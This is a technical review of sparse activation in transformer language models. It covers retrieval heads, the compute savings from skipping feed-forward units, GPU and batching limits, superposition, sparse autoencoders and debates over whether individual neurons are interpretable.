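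Designs with stronger sinks can also predict text better, which we might not expect if closed heads were mostly waste. When Sun and colleagues kept the total size of the attention layer fixed and divided it into fewer, larger heads, sinks became stronger and perplexity improved. Larger heads may be better for other reasons, so this doesn't show that sinks help, but it is evidence against using them as a sign of a badly used layer.

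Heads that copy information from earlier in a text show in the most detail how use shifts over time. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) hid a sentence in a long document and asked models to reproduce it. They counted a head as retrieving at a given step if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model wrote next. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads (about 1 percent) retrieved at each step, but 238 (23 percent) did so at some step during the task. Even between neighbouring steps, the sets of retrieving heads overlapped by only 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

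Lin and colleagues then switched off the heads that were retrieving at each step, and the model failed almost completely. Switching off the same number of heads from a fixed list of the best retrievers did much less damage. The comparison favours the changing set, because the researchers chose it by first running the model normally to see which heads pointed to the right word. Retrieval is also only one job, so a head that isn't retrieving may be open for another reason. Still, a ranking by average activity misses many of the heads that matter at a particular step.

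*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), an earlier study of the same kind of head, found that the strongest retrieval heads are active whatever the model has to find, while weaker ones activate for different parts of the information. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some of the retrieval heads switched off, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, the model recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Switching off random other heads made no difference.

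## How much computation can near-zero gates save?

A gate value of 0.01 saves no computation by itself. The network still computes the signal, multiplies it by 0.01 and multiplies the result by the output weights. *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this for a method that gives every unit a sigmoid gate during training. The number of multiplications stays the same however few gates are open. Accuracy can look nearly perfect at this stage, because later layers that normalise their inputs often undo the shrinking. The network saves computation only when a threshold sets every gate to exactly 0 or 1 and the network leaves out the units at 0.

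Saving computation also requires identifying which units to skip before computing them. In a SwiGLU layer the gates can identify these units, but computing the gates is a large part of the layer's work.

### The cost of a SwiGLU layer

The three weight matrices of a SwiGLU layer produce the gates, the signals (the up-projection) and the output. They have the same number of weights, so each accounts for about a third of the layer's arithmetic. If the layer computes all the gates and then skips a share s of the units, it avoids that share of the other two multiplications:

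cost relative to the full layer = 1/3 + (2/3)(1 − s)

At s = 0.9 the cost is 0.4, so skipping nine tenths of the units removes only 60 percent of the work. The gain for the whole model is smaller again, because attention still takes as long as before. If the feed-forward layers take a share f of the run time,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f · cost)

If gated layers account for 60% of a model's computation (f = 0.6) and skipping units cuts the computation in those layers to 40% of the original, the model runs 1 / (0.4 + 0.24) = 1.56 times as fast. Even if the layers skipped every unit, the speed-up would be only 1.67, because they would still have to compute the gates, which is a third of their original computation.

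Szatkowski and colleagues report that earlier methods achieved speed-ups of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times. With the same f, the formula gives these speed-ups when a layer skips 58 to 83 percent of its units. Most models can't skip that many units, chosen by gate size, without further training. The next table applies the formula to Llama 3.1 8B, using its critical sparsity (the share of entries it can lose while keeping 99 percent of its accuracy) and f = 0.6.

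| What the layer uses to decide | Share skipped | Work left in the layer | Speed-up of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 28.0% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Layer input | 37.3% | 75% | 1.18 |
| Products, after computing them all | 51.9% | 83% | 1.12 |
| Products, if it knew them in advance | 51.9% | 48% | 1.45 |

The products of gate and signal are the best guide to which units the model can do without, but calculating them takes two thirds of the layer's computation. Most research on skipping tries to get close to the last row of the table.

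### Skipping by input

The cheapest way to decide looks only at the vector that enters a matrix. Multiplying a matrix W by a vector x gives a sum of the matrix's columns, each scaled by one entry of the vector:

Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

If x₂ is close to zero, the software can leave out column w₂. This requires no gates or training, and the software can treat the attention matrices the same way. However, the omitted terms can add up. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026) notes that the total error depends on the directions of the omitted columns as well as the sizes of the entries.

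*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method of this kind called TEAL. Models using TEAL lost almost no accuracy with 25 percent of the entries skipped and little with 40 percent, but most degraded significantly at 65 percent. The paper also reports that CATS, a gate-based method that works only in the feed-forward layers, had to set 89.7 percent of the products in those layers to zero to reach an average of 40 percent over all the matrices of Llama-2-7B. TEAL avoids such extremes by spreading the skipping over every matrix.

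*R-Sparse* (2025) adds a small matrix that approximates part of the skipped computation. It reported comparable performance on ten tasks and a 43 percent gain in end-to-end efficiency with half of the model's computation skipped.

Input-based methods break down when they skip more. Liu and colleagues, who test TEAL as a competitor in their *Prox* experiments, attribute this to compounding errors. Skipping entries of the layer's input changes every gate and every signal, and the method then uses these altered values to choose which products to keep.

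### Skipping by gate

Gate values poorly predict which units can be removed from an unmodified model, but Yin and Li overcame this with about 30 billion tokens of extra training, during which each layer kept only the units with the largest gates.

Llama-3.1-8B originally averaged 67.7 percent accuracy on eight tests. After extra training, it averaged 66.0 percent with 75 percent of the units dropped and 65.0 percent with 85 percent dropped. R-Sparse, the best of three methods without training, scored 57.0 and 44.8 percent at the same two levels. The trained model's text prediction worsened more than its accuracy figures suggest. With 75 percent of the units dropped, its perplexity on encyclopaedia articles rose from 6.2 to 7.9, perhaps partly because the extra training used web text.

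According to the formula, dropping 75 percent of the units halves the layer's work, and dropping 85 percent reduces it to 43 percent. With f = 0.6, the whole model would run 1.43 or 1.52 times as fast, respectively. These speedups are estimates, because Yin and Li timed only the feed-forward matrix multiplications.

They also stored the gate matrix at lower precision. It mainly has to rank the units, so it may tolerate coarser numbers than the matrices that compute the output. They used 2 bits per weight for the gate and attention matrices and 4 bits for the other two feed-forward matrices, instead of the usual 16. In a layer that drops 75 percent of its units, the chip then has to read a third as much weight data as in a full 4-bit layer, compared with half if the gate matrix also used 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.6 percent with these weights, 1.4 points below the version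 with the same sparsity and 16-bit weights.

### Skipping with a predictor

A predictor is a small extra computation that estimates which units will matter before the layer runs. If it is accurate, the layer can skip work in all three matrices. But the predictor takes time to run, and its mistakes remove units that matter.

The time spent predicting which units will be active can cancel the time saved by skipping the others. In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer network to make this prediction for each feed-forward layer of the ReLU model OPT-66B. When many units were active, the predictor and the reduced layer together took about as long as the full layer, and sometimes longer.

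Prox needs no training. It keeps rough copies of the gate and up-projection matrices with 4 bits per weight, which take about a third as long to multiply as the 16-bit originals. For each token it works in two steps:

1. It multiplies the larger entries of the input by the rough copies, which gives an approximate product for every unit.
2. It keeps the units with the largest approximate products and computes those exactly with the original weights.

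To avoid 70 percent of the layer's work, Prox skips 70 percent of the input entries in the first step and 76.7 percent of the units in the second. In Qwen3-8B, the units it selected at this setting overlapped by about 82 percent with those selected using the exact products. When Liu and colleagues skipped the exact second step and passed the rough products straight to the output matrix, the model's average score fell from 68.6 to 44.3.

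The next table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B, which scores 76.1 on average when it skips nothing. The first column gives the share of feed-forward computation that each method avoids, after accounting for the computation used to choose what to skip.

| Work avoided | By gate (CATS) | By up-projection | By input (TEAL) | Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59.6 | 73.6 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| 50% | 49.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
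| 60% | 27.6 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| 70% | impossible | impossible | 63.3 | 68.6 |

A method that computes one of the three matrices in full can avoid at most two thirds of the work, and it has to drop 90 percent of the units to avoid 60 percent of it. This explains much of the collapse in the first two columns.

On an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, models using Prox generated text 1.51 to 1.75 times faster when 60 percent of the work was skipped, and 1.65 to 1.99 times faster when 70 percent was skipped. Across ten models, the average score fell by 0.4 to 4.7 points at 60 percent and by 3.1 to 12.4 points at 70 percent. Liu and colleagues call the loss minimal, which fits the results at 60 percent better than those at 70 percent.

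These speed-ups exceed the usual 1.3 to 1.5 times partly because the feed-forward layers took more than 60 percent of the time. Qwen3-8B took 21.4 milliseconds per token on this card without Prox. With Prox at 70 percent it took 11.8, including 5.2 for the feed-forward layers. If everything else took equally long in both runs, the feed-forward layers originally took about 14.8 milliseconds, or 69 percent of the total. On the A100, a data-centre chip with faster memory, the same setting gave only 1.21 to 1.64 times the original speed.

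### Why scattered zeros are hard for a GPU

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, are fastest when they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. If the non-zero entries are scattered, the chip has to store the position of each one, look it up and fetch weights from separate places in memory. These extra steps can take longer than the multiplications they avoid.

The problem predates language models and also occurs on ordinary processors. Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021), in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One*, multiplied matrices on one with highly tuned software. When 96 percent of one matrix was zero, the calculation needed a twenty-fifth of the multiplications but ran only about twice as fast. With fewer zeros, it ran slower than the full calculation. *Unlocking Full Efficiency of Token Filtering in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that existing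 sparse routines were faster than dense ones only with more than 95 percent zeros, and were slower at 30 to 50 percent.

Cetin and colleagues wrote new GPU software for their ReLU models, in which more than 99 percent of the feed-forward units are off for a typical token. A GPU splits a large multiplication into tiles and computes them separately. The standard compact format gathers the non-zero values of a whole row, so the GPU must either wait for other tiles to finish or make a second pass. The new format packs the non-zero values within each tile as the GPU produces them.

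Even so, their 2-billion-parameter model processed text only 20.5 percent faster than an ordinary one and used 17 percent less energy per token. With f = 0.6, the formula predicts that a model this sparse would run 1.66 times as fast. Part of the shortfall arises because GPUs do dense work quickly. The number of active units also varies a great deal between tokens, and the maximum in a layer is often more than ten times the average.

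Prox gained more with much less sparsity mainly because it ran under different conditions. When a model writes one token at a time for one user, the chip uses each weight once and spends most of its time moving weights from memory, so skipping a unit avoids a slow transfer. Cetin and colleagues processed many tokens together, so the chip loaded each weight once for all of them. Speed was then limited by arithmetic, which is fast with dense multiplication.

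Making several tokens share one set of units also suits the hardware, because the chip can then multiply smaller, dense matrices. *Fast Forward* (2026) does this while a model processes its prompt. A trained predictor scores every unit for a block of tokens and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the whole block. The drawback is that tokens get the same units even when different ones would suit them better, which reduced accuracy in *Not All Loops Cost the Same*.

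### Many requests at once

Companies that serve language models usually process many users' requests together in a batch. If the requests share one multiplication, the layer must compute every unit that any of them needs. Suppose each request uses a random tenth of the units. The share that a batch of B requests uses is then

1 − 0.9ᴮ

If each request independently uses 10 percent of a layer's units, a batch of eight uses 57 percent of them and a batch of 32 uses 97 percent. With f = 0.6 and skipping by gate, the speed-up falls from 1.56 for one request to 1.21 for eight and 1.01 for 32.

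Real requests overlap more than random ones, but Shrestha and colleagues also found that sparsity fell as batches grew. In OPT-66B, the early layers stayed sparse in large batches because fewer than 1 percent of their units were active for a typical token, while the later layers became dense. Llama-2-7B versions with ReLU lost their sparsity quickly. In a simulated batch of 10,000 samples, even the early OPT layers came close to using all their units, which is hard to reconcile with the many dead units that Voita and colleagues counted in early layers of the same model.

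Prox supports only one request at a time, which suits a phone or laptop better than a data centre. The same limit affects its use with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The check requires every unit that any of those tokens needs. Szatkowski and colleagues point out that speculative decoding can make a model up to four times faster without changing its output, and they recommend adding activation sparsity to such methods.

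### Weights stored off the chip

Skipping units helps most when the model doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory. The GPU then fetches weights over a slower connection, and it can avoid fetching the columns for the skipped entries, as *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation* describes. If fetching feed-forward weights takes nearly all the run time, f is close to 1, and skipping 90 percent of the units by gate makes the model almost 2.5 times faster instead of 1.56 times. A perfect prediction that let the GPU skip the same units in all three matrices would make the model almost ten times faster.

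The choice of signal matters more here, because the weights to fetch must be chosen before the GPU can start. *FloE* (2025), a method for running mixture-of-experts models on GPUs with little memory, compares the options. Choosing by the products is the most accurate, but it saves work only in the last matrix, and the products are hard to predict. At the same sparsity, choosing by the up-projection gave better text than choosing by the gate, which agrees with the *Prox* comparison. Prox's rough copies might also suit this setting, since a GPU could keep them in its own memory and fetch only the chosen units' full weights. The copies add about 12 percent to the storage needed for the weights.

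### Models designed to be sparse

Google built sparse activation into Gemma 3n, the model family presented in *Introducing Gemma 3n* (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025). Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation lists "Activation Sparsity with Statistical Top-k" as a new feature and links to *Spark Transformer* (2025) for the method. According to pccx's *Gemma 3N*, the notes of an independent hardware project, the model sets 95 percent of the gates to zero in its first ten feed-forward layers and runs the other 25 layers normally.

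The rule replaces a slow sort with two quick statistics. For each token the layer takes the weighted sums z that feed its gates and computes

cutoff = mean(z) + 1.645 · standard deviation(z)

gate = GELU(max(0, z − cutoff))

If the sums follow a bell curve, 5 percent of them exceed the cutoff. The rest give a gate of exactly 0, so software can skip those units without changing the output. By the formula for computation, a layer with 95 percent of its gates at zero needs 37 percent of the usual work. Averaged over all 35 layers, feed-forward work falls to 82 percent of the usual amount. With f = 0.6, the model would run 1.12 times faster if the software skipped the zeros.

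Designers can also choose an activation function that produces many exact zeros throughout. In Nemotron-H, the squared-ReLU model that *BitSparse* examined, the share of zeros stayed close to its average of 92.7 percent, and the least sparse of 256 test batches had 91.8 percent. Software can use such a steady share to decide how much compact storage to set aside for the activations.

*BlockFFN* (2025) is a mixture-of-experts model with ReLU gates on its experts. It is trained to use the same experts for neighbouring tokens so that they can share computation. More than 70 percent of the gates stay closed across whole chunks of eight tokens. On the Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and other devices, its software ran up to 3.67 times faster than ordinary token-by-token generation.

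### Gates on attention outputs

The gate of Qiu and colleagues saves very little computation in its usual form, because the layer applies it after the heads have compared queries with keys and averaged the values. Only the multiplication by the output matrix remains. In a layer with vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, that matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and computing a gate for every dimension requires another matrix of the same size. Even if all the gates were zero, skipping the output matrix would save only as much computation as the gates added.

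A single gate per head needs far fewer weights, about 131,000 in the same layer. It also depends only on the vector that enters the layer, so the model could compute it first and skip the heads whose gates are nearly closed. Since a sigmoid never reaches zero, this would require choosing a threshold and measuring how much accuracy is lost. The hidden gate that an attention sink creates can't be used this way, because its value is available only after the layer has computed the attention weights.

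Shrestha and colleagues showed that choosing heads in advance can work in models without gates. A small predictor estimates which heads will have the largest outputs, and only those heads run their attention step. The layer still computes queries, keys and values for every head, because later tokens may need them. Each request has its own keys and values and can therefore use a different set of heads, so the saving does not shrink as the batch grows.

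In OPT-66B, skipping both units and heads made text generation 1.66 times faster for a single request and 2.2 times faster for a batch of 64. Llama-2-7B ran up to 1.85 times faster with half of its heads active in every layer but the first. Its average score on nine tests fell from 60.8 to 59.4 percent, but its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell more, from 41.8 to 35.6 percent.

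## How much can a mostly inactive layer represent, and can its units be read?

For each token, a gated layer conveys which units are on and how strongly. The set of active units alone can distinguish an enormous number of inputs, even when nearly all units are off.

### Counting the patterns

Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, each either on or off, and exactly k of them are on for every token. The number of different sets of active units is

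1000! / (k! · (1000 − k)!)

The table converts this number to bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 10 bits distinguish about a thousand cases.

| Units on | Possible patterns | Bits | Bits per active unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ | 191 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ | 995 | 2.0 |

A layer with 30 active units has far fewer possible patterns than one with 500, but still more than any model could use. Six active units are enough to give every token in a sample of 10 trillion its own pattern. Going from 500 active units to 30 removes 94 percent of the activity but only 81 percent of the bits the pattern can encode, so each remaining active unit carries about three times as much information.

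These figures are upper limits. If the same 30 units are on for every token, as in arrangement B, the layer has only one pattern and carries 0 bits, even though its mean gate value is still 0.03. To carry information this way, the layer has to use different units for different tokens, as T5 did. T5-Base has about 83 of 3,072 units on, so the formula gives at most 546 bits per layer. The true figure is lower because some of T5's units are on far more often than others.

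Later layers must also distinguish the patterns. Two sets that share 29 of their 30 units produce similar outputs, so a small disturbance could make one look like the other. Sets with no units in common are the hardest to confuse, but 1,000 units make only 33 separate groups of 30. The usable number of patterns is therefore between 33 and 2.4 × 10⁵⁷, depending on how much overlap the sets can have before later layers confuse them.

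### Superposition

In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic gave an influential account of such overlap, which they called superposition. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the hypothesis that a model can encode many more concepts than a layer has dimensions. Each concept, or feature, gets its own direction, a fixed pattern of values across the layer. The directions can't all be at right angles, so features interfere, but the interference stays small if only a few features are present in each input.

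Three features in two dimensions are enough to show this. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds up the directions of the features that are present. To read one feature, a later layer multiplies each of the sum's two entries by the matching entry of that feature's direction, adds the results, and sets a negative total to zero.

| Features present | Layer's two numbers | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
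|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one of the three features is present, it is recovered exactly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature is present for 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, two or more coincide for about 3 tokens in 10,000. If each is present for half of tokens, two or more coincide for half of tokens, and the scheme is nearly useless.

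In a larger layer, the interference depends on how many features are present at once. If the directions are random, reading one feature while k others are present gives a typical error of

√(k / n)

where n is the number of dimensions. Suppose a layer with 1,000 dimensions stores 10,000 features, and a later layer counts any reading above 0.5 as present. With 10 features present, the typical error is 0.1 and false alarms almost never happen. With 30 present, the error is 0.17 and about 19 absent features look present. With 100, there are more than 500 false alarms. Training can find better directions than random ones, but the number of features present still has to be small compared with the number of dimensions.

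A layer that holds more features than it has dimensions works only if most features are absent for most tokens. Low activity may be a sign that a layer is using its full capacity, but a layer that has learned very little can be just as inactive.

Because of superposition, a unit can also be rarely active without having a clear meaning. Suppose each of 10,000 features turns on its own random set of 30 units out of 1,000, and each token contains one feature. Then 3 percent of units are on for a token, and a typical unit is off for 97 percent of tokens. But that unit takes part in about 300 unrelated features, so we learn little about a token from seeing the unit on.

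Researchers disagree about whether feed-forward layers work this way. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not among its feed-forward neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. The dimensions of Meta's 30-billion-parameter model support the second point, since just over a million feed-forward units all write to one vector of about 6,650 numbers. She also notes that VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, finds fewer live subcomponents in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

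### Sparse autoencoders: separating "whether" from "how strongly"

If units do mix features, researchers have to look for the features elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here M is much larger than the number of dimensions, and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one token. The standard loss for training the autoencoder is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. The second term pushes most features to zero but also makes the active ones too weak. For one feature with a true strength of 1 and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 0.5, half the true strength.

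Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed this by giving each feature a gate, which is exactly 0 or 1 and turns the feature on or off, and a separate ReLU that estimates its strength. The penalty applies only to the gate's side, so it no longer weakens active features. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope for training to follow, so they penalised the positive part of the weighted sum behind the gate and added a loss term that trains those positive parts to reconstruct the activations too. The two sides share most of their weights, so the change adds only two numbers per feature.

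They tested the design on models of up to 7 billion parameters. It needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction and largely removed the bias towards weak strengths. Because it takes up to 50 percent more computation to train, they gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 percent more features. Human raters who didn't know which type they were seeing found the two about equally interpretable, but the study was too small to show whether either was better.

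Later work weakened confidence that autoencoders can stand in for the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the best autoencoder's reconstruction usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth of the computation. Neel Nanda, who worked on the gated design, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of training computation well.

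Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, even though sparsity was supposed to be the autoencoder's main advantage. They used the neurons to trace which parts of a model cause a given output, without training a second network.

### The case for reading neurons directly

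Early attempts to interpret individual neurons had mostly failed. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Results were little better in two 2023 studies of language models. In Anthropic's study, the rater gave the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In OpenAI's, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

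Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, recounts these results in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and argues that researchers misread them. His language-model figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. The audits treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" because they push the prediction in opposite directions. This happens because the neuron adds its activation times one fixed output vector.

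| Share of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | What the audits found |
|---|---|
| about 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as neurons expanding from one feature to related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until a closer look showed that it was often predicting that "boat" would come next.

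His best evidence against superposition comes from image models. The last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responded to cars in general, while in the larger ones, separate neurons responded to particular kinds of car. If lack of room forced networks to represent unrelated things with the same neurons, the small versions should have been much harder to read.

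The 90 percent figure is less certain than the image results. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. When he looked only at strong activations, in small samples, about 97 percent of neurons had no arbitrary mixtures.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of its expert neurons' activations to zero for each token raised the loss by 2.9 percent. This is a higher tolerance than Ge found in a model with about a billion parameters, where dropping 80 percent of the products raised the loss by 2.6 percent.

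Most of the neurons in the Qwen model had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description recovered 73 percent of the damage that removing the neuron caused, relative to the most that any simulation could recover.
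- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is a fairly easy alternative to rule out, so the last two results are more impressive. Tigges and colleagues also found that the strongest activations mattered most to the model and were the easiest to describe. Some neurons were still mixed.

### What a neuron adds

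Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier studies usually described a neuron by the text that turns it on. They used the J-lens, a tool from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of the concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer, averaged over many texts. It can then show which tokens any direction at the earlier layer makes more or less likely.

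In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and anyone who reads the vector with the usual sign will get the neuron's effect backwards.

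Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations of neurons by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be readable.

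The 1 percent figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. A neuron could add "John" for one text and something unrelated for another, but never both at once. Such a neuron would pass the first test but might fail the second.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on practical tasks. Single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

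### Objections

Critics of this work mostly accept the measurements but question how far they extend. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. The point of interpreting a model is to anticipate its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so a method that explains ordinary text may not help with gibberish, attempts to break the model's safeguards, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post identifies these gaps but doesn't test them, so it doesn't show that the method fails there.

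inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the zeroing experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, which agrees well with the critical sparsity of 74 percent that Szatkowski and colleagues measured for that largest model. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose in every family of ordinary, non-expert models.

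| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if each neuron had a clear meaning, a complete account of how Gemma 3 27B handles one token would involve about 286,000 neurons. Most of them probably matter little to any one feature of the answer, so an account of one feature can be much shorter, but it requires finding the neurons that matter.

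The low figure from Tigges and colleagues also depends on what they counted. They left out the shared expert, which runs for every token. inneratom-ai calculates that with the shared expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together.

Other work raises doubts about giving each neuron a single fixed meaning. Haider (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, ties concepts to ranges of activation within one neuron. Changing only the relevant range altered the target concept and damaged other abilities much less than switching off the whole neuron did. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. If neurons behaved like this, a researcher would need to know the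 size of the gate as well as the neuron's direction to tell what the neuron adds. Hewitt trained the vector to have this property, though, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary neurons have it.

### A layer with eight active units

Instead of looking for readable units in an existing design, Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built a layer in which very few units are on by construction. It works like a mixture-of-experts layer whose experts each consist of one neuron:

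y = Σ gᵢ(x) · vᵢ(x) · wᵢ, summed over the 8 units with the highest scores

A gating network scores all the units and sets every gate outside the top 8 to zero. The full layer adds up several such groups in parallel. To avoid computing a separate score for every unit, the network computes two short lists of scores and gives each unit one entry from each list. Two lists of 1,000 scores are enough for a million units, since they form a million pairs. There are still about 2.5 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 8 active units from a million.

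The signals have no activation function. Schug found that adding ReLU, GELU or SiLU to models of 1.2 billion parameters worsened perplexity from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1. Choosing the units is already a non-linear step, because the choice depends on the input.

In the main comparison, Schug replaced every feed-forward layer and gave each design the same training computation, at four budgets. The new layer's perplexity was competitive with or better than that of ordinary layers, SwiGLU layers and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer. In the largest models, less than 0.1 percent of the feed-forward weights were active per token. The comparison counts arithmetic, not running time, and scattered active units run slowly on current chips.

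Once the gates are fixed, the layer is linear, so a token's set of gates identifies the whole computation. Schug used this to study a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. He collected the gates for 128 new stories and made a map that placed similar sets of gates close together. In the second layer, forms of "to be" made up one cluster, punctuation marks made up others, and characters' names lay near the pronouns.

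The nearest matches for a single token were often meaningful too. In the third layer, the gates for "dog" resembled those for "bunny", "kitten" and "mouse", and the gates for "Max" resembled those for other names. But the matches for "wore" were distant and had no apparent connection to it.

Clusters could form even if the model didn't rely on them, so Schug also changed the gates directly. He took pairs of prompts such as "The turtle was", where the stories usually continue with "slow", and ran the model on one prompt with the gates from the other. The signals still came from the original noun. He then measured how far the prediction moved towards the other noun's adjective:

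effect = (m_changed − m_original) / (m_other − m_original)

Here m is the model's preference for the original adjective over the other one. The effect is 0 if the new gates change nothing and 1 if the model behaves as it would if given the other prompt.

Changing the gates in all the layers had a moderate effect, so the choice of active units encodes part of the fact. The effect was larger at the noun than at the last word before the prediction, which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reads the noun. The second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but changing all the layers together had a much larger one. Schug suggests that the rest of the fact may be stored elsewhere, for example in the vectors that represent the words.

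### Is it the sparsity that makes units readable?

Sparsity reduces the number of units to inspect. It is harder to establish whether it also makes each unit easier to understand, because most of the evidence doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from other effects.

Voita and colleagues found token detectors in OPT that are sparse and easy to read, but they selected these units for responding to only a few tokens. Schug's units are both sparse and linear, and he didn't compare their readability with that of units in a dense model trained on the same stories. Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations were easier to describe than weak ones, but they compared activations of the same neuron, not sparse neurons with dense ones.

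Mixture-of-experts models provide a more direct comparison. Herbst and colleagues, cited by Schug, found that expert neurons tend to mix fewer unrelated concepts as the models become sparser. But part of this selectivity may come from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. inneratom-ai tested this in two models by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. The test didn't include the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

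In InceptionV1, ordinary changes to the architecture made nearly all the last layer's neurons readable, which also suggests that other design choices can matter a lot. If superposition occurs in feed-forward layers, it would produce units that are rarely on and have many meanings.

Cetin and colleagues have already trained models that would allow a cleaner test, because they are alike except for a penalty that made some of them far sparser. If raters who didn't know which model each unit came from found the sparser models' units easier to describe, sparsity would be the likely reason.
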